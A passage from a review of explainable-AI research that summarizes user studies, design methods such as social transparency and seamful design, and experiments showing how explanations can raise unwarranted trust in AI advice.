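Most automated decisions about people matter much less than a loan. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 regular Facebook users about the posts and advertisements the site recommends. The users mainly wanted an explanation when something unfamiliar appeared, and they wanted to know how the site used their data. They asked for short, non-technical explanations and some control to correct bad recommendations.

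An experiment on hiring gives a clearer picture of how much people value an explanation compared with such control. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between two imaginary hiring systems. They randomly varied the systems' features to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system.

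| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

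Job seekers valued an explanation, but they valued having a human decide about twice as much. They valued the explanation about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted explanations only to catch mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were more common. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value fair procedures partly for their own sake. Applicants may also have failed to work out how an explanation could expose an error, as happened in Chan's second lending experiment.

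The participants read the phrase "meaningful explanation" but no actual explanation, and no employer had rejected them in the experiment. Their choices therefore show what people want from a hiring system before they apply, but not whether an explanation would help a wrongly rejected applicant win an appeal.

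## Design studies: showing colleagues' past decisions and the system's mismatches

Scenario-based design can give researchers more detailed reactions than the hiring experiment, in which job seekers reacted to a phrase. Researchers write a story about someone using a future system, put the participant in that person's place, and ask what the participant would do. Ehsan and his colleagues used this method to develop two ideas that follow from the argument that explanation extends beyond the model. One is social transparency, which shows users how colleagues handled the AI's earlier advice. The other is to show users a system's seams, the mismatches between what its designers assumed and the conditions in which people use it.

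### A price and three colleagues

*Expanding Explainability* (2021), by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, began with four workshops for 21 people from eight technology companies. The participants sketched screens for AI tools in sales, hiring, healthcare and cybersecurity, and discussed what they would want to know about other people who used the same tool. They settled on who did what with the AI's output, when and why, which the researchers call the 4W.

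The researchers then interviewed 29 people from six companies, most of whom worked in sales, cybersecurity or healthcare. Each played a salesperson quoting a client a price for a piece of software. An AI recommended $100 and listed the factors behind its recommendation, such as the product's cost and the seller's quota. Each participant named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.

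The interviewer next reveals how many colleagues received such a recommendation in the past and how many of them sold at the AI's price. The interviewer then shows the records of three colleagues, one at a time. Each record gives the colleague's name, photo and job title, the date, whether the colleague accepted the AI's price, whether the client bought, and a short comment with the reason. In one record, a director sold below cost to keep a customer. Afterwards, the participant gives a final price and confidence rating.

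| | After the AI's price and reasons | After the colleagues' records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of the prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the records helped people set prices more cautiously.

The results are evidence that the records influenced people, but not that they improved anyone's decision. The client was fictional, so no price was right or wrong. A low price is cautious if the main danger is losing the client, but reckless if the client would have paid $100. The records also favored a discount, and people who read that a director sold below cost will probably lower their price whether or not the director's decision was wise. The study had no control group, so some people may have changed their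 answers just because the interviewer asked twice.

The narrower spread of prices, measured by the standard deviation, is also ambiguous. Participants may have converged because they all learned something useful about the client, or because they all copied the same director. To tell which, researchers would need clients whose limits they knew and some records that were misleading. Ehsan and colleagues describe their study as formative, meaning it was intended to develop the idea, and say that readers should not treat it as an evaluation.

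### What people learned from the records

The interviews are more informative about why people wanted the records. Ehsan and colleagues sort what participants learned into three levels of context.

| Level | What the records reveal | How a participant might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | How the AI's past recommendations turned out | To judge how far to trust the AI |
| Decision-making | Facts about similar cases that the model does not have | To adjust the price for this client |
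| Organizational | What the company values and permits, and who knows what | To decide whether a discount is acceptable, or whom to call |

At the decision-making level, participants talked about "crew knowledge", the informal know-how a team picks up on the job, such as where a client's loyalties lie or which project is using up its budget. Some used this knowledge critically. One seller noticed that an earlier discount had been given under different circumstances and that the client was now growing, and concluded that the price should go back up.

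At the organizational level, several participants took the director's discount as permission to offer one themselves. A cybersecurity analyst said people fear looking foolish if they follow the AI and it is wrong, but feel safer if a colleague has done something similar, because this "distributes the risk". The firewall analysts had told Ehsan much the same, although sharing the blame does not make the client's network safer.

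Participants also ranked the 4W, with 1 as the most important. "What" had a mean rank of 1.90, followed by "why" (1.97), "who" (3.03) and "when" (3.10). People typically looked at the outcome first, and read the reason if the outcome was interesting. The order stayed the same when they imagined using the 4W in their own work.

### Experiments with other people's opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. Participants judged whether each of 20 movie reviews was positive or negative, and some saw another person's opinion next to an AI's. The AI was right about 15 of the reviews.

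In the first experiment, 428 people saw the AI's answer either alone or with another online worker's answer. The researchers had earlier asked 34 workers to judge the reviews without the AI. As peers, they chose three who usually agreed with the AI, three who agreed about half the time and three who usually disagreed. The published agreement rates also show how well these peers judged the reviews.

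| Group of peers | Agreed with the AI | Were right |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% |

All three kinds of peer reduced participants' over-reliance on the AI and increased their under-reliance. Participants became less likely to follow the AI when a peer disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong, but no more likely to follow it when the peer agreed.

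With high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The AI was right on 15 reviews and wrong on 5. An average participant therefore gained about 0.6 of a correct answer on the reviews the AI got wrong (5 × 0.12) and lost about 0.9 on those it got right (15 × 0.06). The net loss was too small to be statistically significant, so Lu and colleagues report no change in accuracy.

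They add that the balance probably depends on how accurate the AI is. If the two effects stayed the same size, peers' opinions would help overall only with an AI that is right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, those opinions would lead to about four fewer correct decisions in every 100.

In a second experiment, researchers told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI. This made little difference to how they used it. Accuracy was lower in two of the four groups that saw second opinions than among people who saw only the AI's answer.

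The third experiment had 336 participants in three groups, two of which could ask for a second opinion. Only about a third of the people in those two groups ever did. Among the 31 people who asked at least once and had high-agreement peers, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group. People who choose to ask may also differ from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

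These experiments tested only a small part of social transparency. Participants saw an anonymous stranger's verdict without a reason or date, so they had only the "what" of the 4W, and even that lacked the outcome. Many of the strangers were also poor judges, while a salesperson's colleagues usually know the business. Participants were also in a hurry. In the first experiment, half of them finished within 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of almost 300 words. People who are skimming have little to judge by except whether the two answers match. Lu and colleagues suspect that participants used disagreement as a shortcut, and suggest showing the peer's reasons as well.

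Alsobay's MIT thesis, *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction* (2024), reports a preregistered experiment in which participants either talked directly with other people or saw a summary of what others had decided. Neither kind of social information had an average effect on trust in the algorithm, though both changed how much its explanations and feedback on performance affected that trust. Alsobay detected no effect on how well people used the algorithm's advice.

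The summaries in this experiment, like the verdicts in Lu and colleagues' study, lacked the individual stories that the salespeople read. Conversations come closer to social transparency in one respect, because they can include reasons. But a conversation with another participant is not a record of what an experienced colleague did and how it turned out.

The two studies therefore suggest that not all information about other people's choices improves decisions. If social transparency does improve them, the benefit probably comes from seeing the reasons for those choices and their outcomes. Researchers could test this by showing some people the full records and others only the choices.

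### Herding, surveillance and stale comments

Several people interviewed in 2021 also worried that social transparency could lead to groupthink, or to giving too much weight to a senior person or a friend. A human resources manager thought this would do more harm in hiring than in sales.

Herding also makes the records less informative. Suppose each colleague judges the AI's recommendations correctly 70% of the time, and good and bad recommendations are equally common. If three colleagues decide independently and all accept a recommendation, the chance that it is good is 93%. If the second and third copied the first, the screen would look the same, but the chance would be only 70%.

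Some participants suggested hiding names or showing only totals. Hiding names would stop people from deferring to the director, but totals might encourage them to follow the majority. A system could instead ask each user for a judgment before revealing the records, as the interviewers did, and show later users these first judgments, which would at least be independent of what colleagues had done in the same case. However, in the interviews, committing to a price first did not stop people from moving toward the group.

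The other main worry was surveillance, because a record that lets colleagues learn from a decision also lets managers see who made it. One senior security analyst valued the records for investigating attacks, but warned that companies that love to monitor their staff would abuse them. Most salespeople were happy to show names and photos, while many participants from healthcare and government had concerns. Participants proposed showing only a person's role and letting each team decide who can see its records. However, in a small team, a job title and a date may still identify someone, and people also wanted names so that they could call a colleague to learn more about a decision.

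Comments also go out of date. A discount from the middle of the pandemic may be a poor guide to this year's prices, and a complaint about the AI may no longer apply after an update. The date on a comment helps with the first problem. For the second, Ehsan and colleagues recommend marking records that predate a change to the model. They also recommend some form of quality control, since vague or careless comments can mislead people. Once there are hundreds of records, they recommend filters to help users find relevant cases.

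All of this depends on people taking the time to write comments, which mostly help whoever has a similar case later rather than the person who wrote them. One designer who works with cancer doctors said the doctors are so busy that it is hard to get any feedback from them.

### Showing where a system does not fit

Colleagues' records can reveal a system's weaknesses only after people have run into them. A team can also look for weaknesses before release and tell users about them. This idea comes from "seamful design", which researchers developed for computing built into everyday surroundings. Seamful design deliberately reveals some imperfections when people can use the information, whereas designers usually try to make technology seamless so that people need not think about how it works. The standard example is a map of Wi-Fi strength around a building, which helps people choose where to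 sit.

Several researchers proposed applying the idea to AI. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) suggested it as a protection against misleading explanations. *Sensible AI* (2022) described a hypothetical diagnostic tool that prompts a doctor to look at similar patients who had a different diagnosis. *Seamful XAI*, by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022), turned the idea into a procedure for design teams. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining language models to non-experts, points out that the seams in this procedure lie in how people build and deploy a system, not inside the model.

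Ehsan and colleagues illustrate a seam with the example of a bank's lending software. The software recommends refusing a loan to Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. Nadia, the loan officer, checks the list of features behind the recommendation and finds nothing wrong. Ahmed has four active loans, and a 2021 rule change raised the limit for applicants from three to five. Nadia doesn't know that the bank last updated the software in 2020, when the limit was still three.

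The procedure has three steps, and the second has three parts. The table applies them to Ahmed's case.

| Step | Question for the team | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagine a breakdown | What could go wrong? | An officer turns away a good customer because the software's reasons look sound |
| 2a. Find a cause | What could we do to make that happen? | Leave the software as it is when the lending rules change |
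| 2b. Locate it | At what stage does the problem arise? | Updates and maintenance |
| 2c. Write down the seam | What did we expect, and what is the reality? | We expected a limit of three active loans, but it is now five |
| 3. Decide whether to show it | Would it help the officer act on the recommendation, contest it or adapt it? | Yes, it gives her grounds to ask for a manual review |

The question in step 2a comes from a method that engineers use in high-risk fields such as nuclear power. People work out how to cause a failure on purpose, which they often find easier than predicting one. For step 2b, the team considers six stages: collecting data, training the model, testing it, entering data once it is in use, using its output, and updating it. In step 3, the team hides any seam that would not help the user, so that the important ones stand out.

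The seam shows Nadia that the refusal rests on an outdated rule, which the usual explanations would not reveal. Feature importance might show that the number of active loans counted heavily against Ahmed, which is true and seems reasonable. A counterfactual explanation might show that the software would approve him if he had only three loans. This is also true, but if Nadia passed it on as advice, Ahmed might pay off a loan that the current rules allow him to keep. Unlike a colleague's opinion, the outdated rule is also part of the refusal's causal history, so it counts as an explanation even on Lewis's strict definition.

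However, the bank may have better options than showing Nadia the seam. A team that can describe the problem this precisely could correct the rule, or send every refused applicant with four or five loans to manual review, so that nobody would have to remember a warning. Ehsan and colleagues agree that teams should fix the seams they can. They mainly want to show users the ones a company can't fix quickly, for instance because an update needs a regulator's approval.

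### What the design teams produced

Ehsan and colleagues tried the procedure with 43 people, including data scientists, designers, product managers, researchers and five loan officers. Each worked through the lending scenario with a facilitator in a session averaging 65 minutes. All but one were new to the idea of seams. Together they wrote 85 seams and chose to show 47 to loan officers. Thirty-five of those seams, including conflicting reports from different credit bureaus, concerned the stages after release.

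Participants then applied the idea to their own work. One described an airline pricing system trained on pre-pandemic data. Travel agents who knew this could have avoided blindly trusting its prices or rejecting them all. Another described a radiation-planning AI trained on data from North American patients. Doctors in South Asia often give fewer, larger doses, partly because of power cuts and machine failures, so they would have good reason to question its plans.

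The study shows that people can learn the procedure in about an hour, at least with help. The researchers gave participants sample breakdowns and seams, walked them through a complete example and guided them as they worked. The participants were probably more motivated than an average product team, because the researchers had chosen them from 258 applicants, favoring those who described their work in detail.

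The software was fictional, so nobody could check whether the seams were real or whether the participants had missed important ones. The study also did not compare loan officers' decisions with and without the seams. Participants said that seams would help users decide when to trust an AI, but a long list of warnings could also make officers reject good recommendations, as disagreement from peers did in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Several participants wanted to know how many decisions each seam affects. At Ahmed's bank, this would be the share of applicants with four or five loans, and an officer who knew that figure would be less likely to doubt the software's recommendations for other applicants.

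The third step also gives companies a lot of discretion. Hiding a trivial seam helps the user, but a company may prefer to hide seams that would embarrass it or put customers off. One participant asked who would win if the product team and the ethics team disagreed about what to show. Others answered that the teams should agree on their goals beforehand. Such an agreement may settle the argument inside the company, but it does not protect the user if the teams agree to hide a serious problem.

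### Comparing what the system offers with what people need

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) offers a framework to help teams find out whether their users need colleagues' records, a list of seams or something else. The idea of a sociotechnical gap comes from Mark Ackerman, who in 2000 described it as the distance between what people need from a system socially and what the technology can support. Ackerman thought designers could never fully close this gap, so the framework aims to help teams understand it and find where they can do something about it.

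The framework has a technical side and a social side, with three topics on each.

| Technical side | Social side |
|---|---|
| Data: where did it come from, and what can it tell us? | Trust: do people trust the AI too much or too little? |
| Model: what can it do, and what can't it do? | Actionability: what do people need before they can act on an explanation? |
| Explanations: what kinds can the system give? | Values: where do the organization's rules conflict with what people need? |

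Teams can start with any topic and return to it as they learn more. For the technical side, they mostly reuse documents many companies already have, along with questions from the XAI question bank. Ehsan and colleagues first wrote new questionnaires, but employees objected to the extra paperwork.

The framework grew out of two cases. In the first, a large technology company had spent $5 million on software that recommended prices to its sales staff. The company said the software was 90% accurate. With each price, it showed a confidence level and the three most important features behind the recommendation. Only 10% of the sellers used it. Junior sellers were in awe of it and avoided it because they felt unable to disagree, while senior sellers thought they knew better. Anyone who overrode a price faced audits and had to take the matter to superiors. Both groups wanted to know what colleagues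 had done.

The researchers first tried a shared spreadsheet. For borderline recommendations, sellers noted whether they had accepted the price and gave a tweet-length reason. Within a week the sheet had over 400 entries, and use of the software rose to 42%. After the company built the 4W into the software itself, use reached 87%. The spreadsheet suggests that people, at least in sales, will contribute if it takes only a few seconds.

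The second case was a prototype that used Facebook posts from consenting patients to help mental health clinicians follow the patients' condition. Interviews and focus groups revealed problems that an explanation of the model would not solve. Clinicians feared being liable if the tool showed a patient getting worse and they could not act. They also thought patients might censor their posts once they knew who was reading them. If a psychiatrist ignored a warning from the tool, a therapist treating the same patient would want to know why. The researchers suggested showing each clinician how the others had used the tool's output, but they did not go beyond proposals in this case.

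Ehsan and colleagues then applied the framework to a cybersecurity company's $10 million tool for managing firewalls, apparently the one Ehsan describes in The Gradient. The tool was 92% accurate, but only 2% of the analysts used it. An analyst had lost her job after following one of its mistaken recommendations, and everybody knew about it. The analysts and researchers adapted the 4W by replacing a colleague's name with their years of experience, and adding whether the decision had stopped the threat and when the tool's data was last updated. Within a month, 93% of the analysts were using the tool, and use averaged 94% over the next four months.

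These figures come from real workplaces, but they measure only how much people used the tool. Ehsan and colleagues conclude from interviews, surveys and workshops that the analysts came to trust the tool appropriately, but they do not report how often analysts followed wrong recommendations or rejected right ones. In principle, the company could have estimated this roughly, since its new records listed both what analysts did and how it turned out.

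It is also hard to say how much of the increase came from the 4W. At the cybersecurity company, managers also revised the staff training and renegotiated the vendor's liability so that less of the burden fell on analysts. Analysts who no longer expect to lose their jobs over the AI's mistakes have a good reason to use it, even without their colleagues' comments. The case for the 4W is stronger at the sales company, where the spreadsheet came before any change to the software. Even there, the researchers had no comparison group, and the attention the project brought to an expensive, neglected tool may have encouraged people to try it.

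In a two-day workshop, 23 employees reviewed the framework favorably. They said it helped departments understand each other and revealed problems they would otherwise have missed. Their main complaint was that it did not specify who should be responsible for each topic, so teams could pass difficult ones back and forth.

### What people can react to before it exists

A scenario can bring out needs that an ordinary interview would probably miss, even though the researchers decide what the imaginary colleagues say. Many participants in the pricing study used AI every day but had never thought of colleagues' decisions as part of explaining it. One data scientist, a self-described expert on explainability, had always learned that only the model's explanations mattered. If an interviewer had asked these people what explanations they wanted, they would most likely have talked about the model. The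 IBM designers did mention that users asked about other people's experiences, but people discussed in detail what such information should contain only when they had a mock-up to respond to.

A scenario also lets people change the design, which participants in an experiment usually cannot do. If researchers had asked doctors to try a screen with names and photos, they might have found that few left comments but not learned why. In the interviews, people from healthcare could object to the names, explain what worried them and suggest showing a person's role instead.

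## Experiments in which explanations raise unwarranted trust

The explanations people say they want in interviews and design scenarios may mislead them. In several controlled experiments, explanations raised people's trust in an AI without giving them good reason to trust it more.

### Pitfalls and dark patterns

Ehsan and Riedl introduced the term "explainability pitfall" in 2021 for an unintended harmful effect of an explanation. The 2024 journal version of *Explainability Pitfalls* gives misplaced trust and overestimating the AI's abilities as examples. These pitfalls differ from dark patterns, which are deliberately designed to mislead or manipulate users.

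In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) described how companies could turn explanations into dark patterns. An online shop might refuse to reveal why it recommended a product until the customer had ordered it. A website might answer a question about one advertisement by showing several more. A system might explain a recommendation by listing "factors such as" a few harmless ones, while leaving out a sensitive one like the user's relationship status. The researchers adapted these examples from known tricks in other software and did not observe them in AI products. Most would irritate people or stop them from looking for an explanation. The incomplete list is more insidious because it could satisfy users while giving them a false picture.

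Intent is an awkward way to separate dark patterns from pitfalls, because users cannot see it and the same screen harms them either way. It can also be hard to identify inside a company. Suppose a team tests two explanations and keeps the one that leads more customers to accept the AI's advice. Nobody decided to deceive customers, but if they now accept more bad advice too, the company has selected a misleading explanation. Ehsan and Riedl partly allow for this when they write that the intent behind a dark pattern can come from incentives, such as putting growth ahead of users' interests. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy, although the harm is no longer unintended once a team has found a pitfall and left it in place. A regulator can forbid deliberate deception, but a team can avoid pitfalls only by looking for them.

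### Three robots that made the same moves

The main example in *Explainability Pitfalls* comes from an experiment reported in *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at a US university and 83 people of similar age and education, recruited online, who had never studied AI and knew no programming.

The set-up resembled the 2017 Frogger study. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, and each succeeded in one video and failed in another. One robot gave a reason in everyday language for each move. Another only announced its moves, with statements such as "I will move right." The third displayed unlabeled numbers.

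The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. If the values were 1.2 for moving left, 3.4 for moving right and 0.8 for moving back, the robot would move right because 3.4 is the highest. Nobody could tell from the numbers whether it was avoiding a boulder or heading for a gap in the lava, because the robot keeps only the estimates, not what produced them. Participants did not know what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

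Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, without ties, and explained their rankings. The robot that gave reasons did best overall. Its odds of getting a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the robot with the numbers. The numbers were the least popular explanation, and their appeal shows only in a direct comparison with the bare statements.

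| Quality | AI students preferred | People without AI training preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Statements | Statements |
| Friendly | Statements | Statements |
| Inspires confidence | No clear preference | Statements |
| Deserves a second chance | No clear preference | Statements |
| Intelligent | Numbers | No clear preference |

The AI students found the robot that gave numbers harder to understand than the one that made statements, but they considered it more intelligent. People without AI training preferred the statements on every quality except intelligence. They did not consider the robot that made the statements more intelligent than the other one.

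The two groups gave different reasons for being impressed. The students took numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, although all three robots used the same one. Many also thought they could use the numbers to find out why the robot had failed if they knew what the numbers meant. A few did guess that the robot chose the action with the highest value, but even they could not have found the cause of a failure from Q-values alone. Some people without AI training were impressed because they could not understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision.

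People without AI training also used the bare statements in a way the researchers had not expected. They took it as a good sign that the robot did what it had announced. This shows that the robot is consistent but not that its moves are good, since it could also announce a move into the lava and then make it.

Ehsan and colleagues present faith in numbers as the pitfall, but by the same standard the everyday reasons deserve at least as much suspicion. Those reasons raised people's opinion of the robot far more, partly through humor and personality, although the robot's moves were no better. A separate language model produced the reasons to sound plausible, much like the Frogger rationales, while the numbers determined each move. The numbers were therefore the most faithful of the three explanations, but they were also the least popular, and the students' mistake was to expect too much from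 them.

The rankings also have limits as evidence of trust. Participants could not give the correct answer, that the robots were equally intelligent, so a slight preference counts as much as a firm belief. They also never had to decide whether to follow a robot. The two groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one group were university students and the other were people who do paid tasks online.

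### Empty explanations and misread charts

An explanation can raise trust even if it contains no information. In a psychology experiment from the 1970s, people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier almost as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one, as long as the favor was small. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with software that recommended meals. Thirty people received a real explanation, an empty or "placebic" one, or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones.

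With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between real and empty explanations. A bad meal recommendation also has minor consequences, as did the small favor at the photocopier, and people may read more carefully when they have more to lose. Still, the result suggests that researchers who measure trust should include an empty explanation for comparison.

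Expertise does not reliably prevent unwarranted trust either. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use two tools for understanding models and then surveyed 197 more. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a type of model that people can read directly. The data scientists were looking for common problems in data and models, which is what such tools are for. They trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

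These participants had more training than the students in *The Who in XAI*, and their charts were correctly labeled. The finding complicates the usual defense of algorithm-centered XAI, that its methods at least serve the people who build models. The methods may well help those people, but a developer who misreads a chart could approve a flawed model that thousands of people use.

### Right and wrong diagnoses

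In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 written cases each, for a total of 3,855 diagnoses. For each case, a student divided 100% among five possible answers, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided the 100% again. Some students, chosen at random, saw explanations with the advice. The AI was right 73% of the time. Students earned more money for themselves and for a patients' charity by putting more on the right answer.

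When the AI was right, explanations raised the average percentage that students assigned to the right answer from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. These figures come from the December 2025 version of the study. An undated and apparently earlier draft by the same team, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6.

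The net effect of the explanations depends on how often the AI is right. At 73%, they add 4.6 points through correct advice (0.73 × 6.3) and subtract 1.3 points through wrong advice (0.27 × 4.9), for a net gain of 3.3. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, they would add 2.5 points and subtract 2.9, for a net loss of 0.4. The two effects cancel out at about 44% accuracy.

Few hospitals would buy an AI that bad, so by this arithmetic explanations help in most realistic cases. But the arithmetic assumes that students would respond the same way to a worse AI and that all points matter equally. If losing a point to wrong advice does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as gaining a point does good, the explanations do net harm even at 73%. That could happen if students mostly gain on cases that a senior doctor would check anyway and lose on cases that nobody else reviews.

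The effect also depended on what students thought before they saw the advice.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | On the right answer, without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped most when students were wrong and the AI was right, and did the most harm when students had been right until the AI contradicted them. But the second row shows that wrong advice did a lot of damage even without an explanation, leaving students with an average of only 35.7% on the answer they had first chosen.

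The study's main measure of over-reliance supports the same conclusion. Khanna and colleagues used the change in a student's confidence after the AI's advice to calculate how accurate the student must have assumed the AI to be. Suppose a student thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four answers, the student should raise that estimate to 82%. A student who raises it to 93% is treating the AI as about 88% accurate.

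Explanations made the AI somewhat more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, students who saw explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate on average, 15.2 points too high. The paper's abstract highlights this gap, but students without explanations already treated the AI as 83.9% accurate in such cases, so the explanations account for only about four of the 15 points. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised the figure by a similar amount, from 75.8% to 79.2%.

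Other medical experiments also found that misleading explanations can do harm, but their results differ on whether correct ones help. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. The effect may also depend on experience. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language-model explanations of skin conditions. Laypeople did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, but experienced primary care doctors benefited in both cases.

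### Blame, and explanations that fit too well

The medical students may simply have found the explanations convincing. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues suggest in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) that explanations also change whom people hold responsible. In their online experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and only some saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers looked separately at cases where people gave up a correct first judgment for the AI's wrong one and cases where the AI corrected a person's mistake.

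Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent gave up fewer correct judgments, but they also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with giving up more correct judgments. The study found no comparable effects on how often the AI corrected people's mistakes.

This could explain why some experiments find that explanations make no difference. If greater scrutiny leads to ten more correct judgments and greater trust leads to ten more mistakes, the totals will be the same with and without explanations. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and measured people's trust and sense of responsibility with questions. People who were already inclined to defer to the AI may therefore have both trusted it more and followed its mistakes. An experiment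 could test the role of responsibility directly by telling half the participants that they would have to justify their decisions to someone else.

An experiment on personalized explanations is more troubling for human-centered XAI, because the agenda recommends personalization. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, worked out the criteria each of 167 participants used to make decisions, then varied how closely the AI's explanations matched them. In two of three tasks, one with objective answers and one about personal preferences, closer matches made people agree with the AI more. In the third, which had higher stakes, closer matches improved people's opinion of the explanations but not their decisions. Matching also made participants more alike in how easily the explanations swayed them.

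Suppose a loan officer cares most about whether applicants have steady jobs. A bank's software rejects someone mainly because of their address, but the explanation emphasizes a recent change of job, which counted only a little. The officer will probably find this sensible and agree with the rejection. An explanation that mentioned the address first might have made the officer question it. The bird-watchers who preferred explanations that resembled their own way of identifying birds could make the same mistake.

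Designers can still use a user's criteria to decide which true facts come first, as long as the explanation doesn't conceal the factors that most influenced the model's output. Participants in the experiment considered inaccurate explanations that matched a user's criteria much less acceptable when the stakes were high, and they broadly expected a system to disclose that it was using them.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

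The best evidence against general pessimism about explanations comes from maze experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people across five studies to find the right exit with help from a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they could gain from it and often decide not to check, so bias and blind trust aren't the only reasons people follow wrong advice.

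In a hypothetical maze task, the AI is wrong one time in five and each right answer pays 10 cents, so catching its mistakes is worth an average of 2 cents per maze. Solving a hard maze takes a minute, which costs 12 cents for a participant who values their time at 12 cents a minute, so it makes sense to accept the AI's answer without checking. If the AI draws its route through the maze, following the line takes five seconds and costs 1 cent, so checking is worthwhile. If a right answer paid a dollar, catching mistakes would be worth 20 cents per maze, and the participant should check even without the line.

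The results fit this account. In hard mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. The route made little difference in easier mazes, which people could check for themselves. Explanations that took more effort to understand helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

Mazes are unusual, however, because a route to the wrong exit has to go wrong somewhere, and anyone who follows the line will find the place. An explanation can reveal a mistake only if it tends to look worse when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its explanations look convincing in 90% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the AI is right is still 80%. If the explanations look convincing in 90% of the cases it gets right but only 30%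 of those it gets wrong, the chance rises to 92% after a convincing explanation and falls to 36% after an unconvincing one.

Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that a language model's explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong diagnoses. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) offers some evidence on this from chest X-rays, separating the correctness of the AI's conclusion from that of its explanation. Explanations helped people when both were correct, but correct explanations of wrong conclusions misled people into agreeing. For instance, an AI could accurately describe a shadow on the lung but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Making explanations more accurate would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

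*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In many important decisions, there is little to verify. A doctor can check the part of an image where an AI reports a fracture, but cannot check whether a patient will have a stroke next year. For such predictions, a reason for each case may be less useful than the kind of information pathologists wanted before using an AI, such as where it tends to fail.

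### Which remedies researchers have tested

Ehsan and Riedl propose remedies at the research, design and organizational levels. Anik and Bunt (2026) add several more in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. Few of these remedies have supporting evidence yet.

| Level | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Study how different kinds of users interpret an explanation | Has revealed pitfalls, such as the faith in numbers |
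| Design | Make users pause or think before they see or accept advice | Reduced over-reliance in an experiment, but people disliked it |
| Design | Show the AI's uncertainty along with its explanation | Did not reduce the harm that explanations caused |
| Design | Reveal details only on request | Did not reliably reduce mental effort; effect on reliance unknown |
| Design | Reveal seams, prompt users with "what if" questions, add warning labels | Proposed, but without a test of users' decisions |
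| Organizations | Train designers and users, audit explanations, keep a register of known pitfalls | Proposed only |

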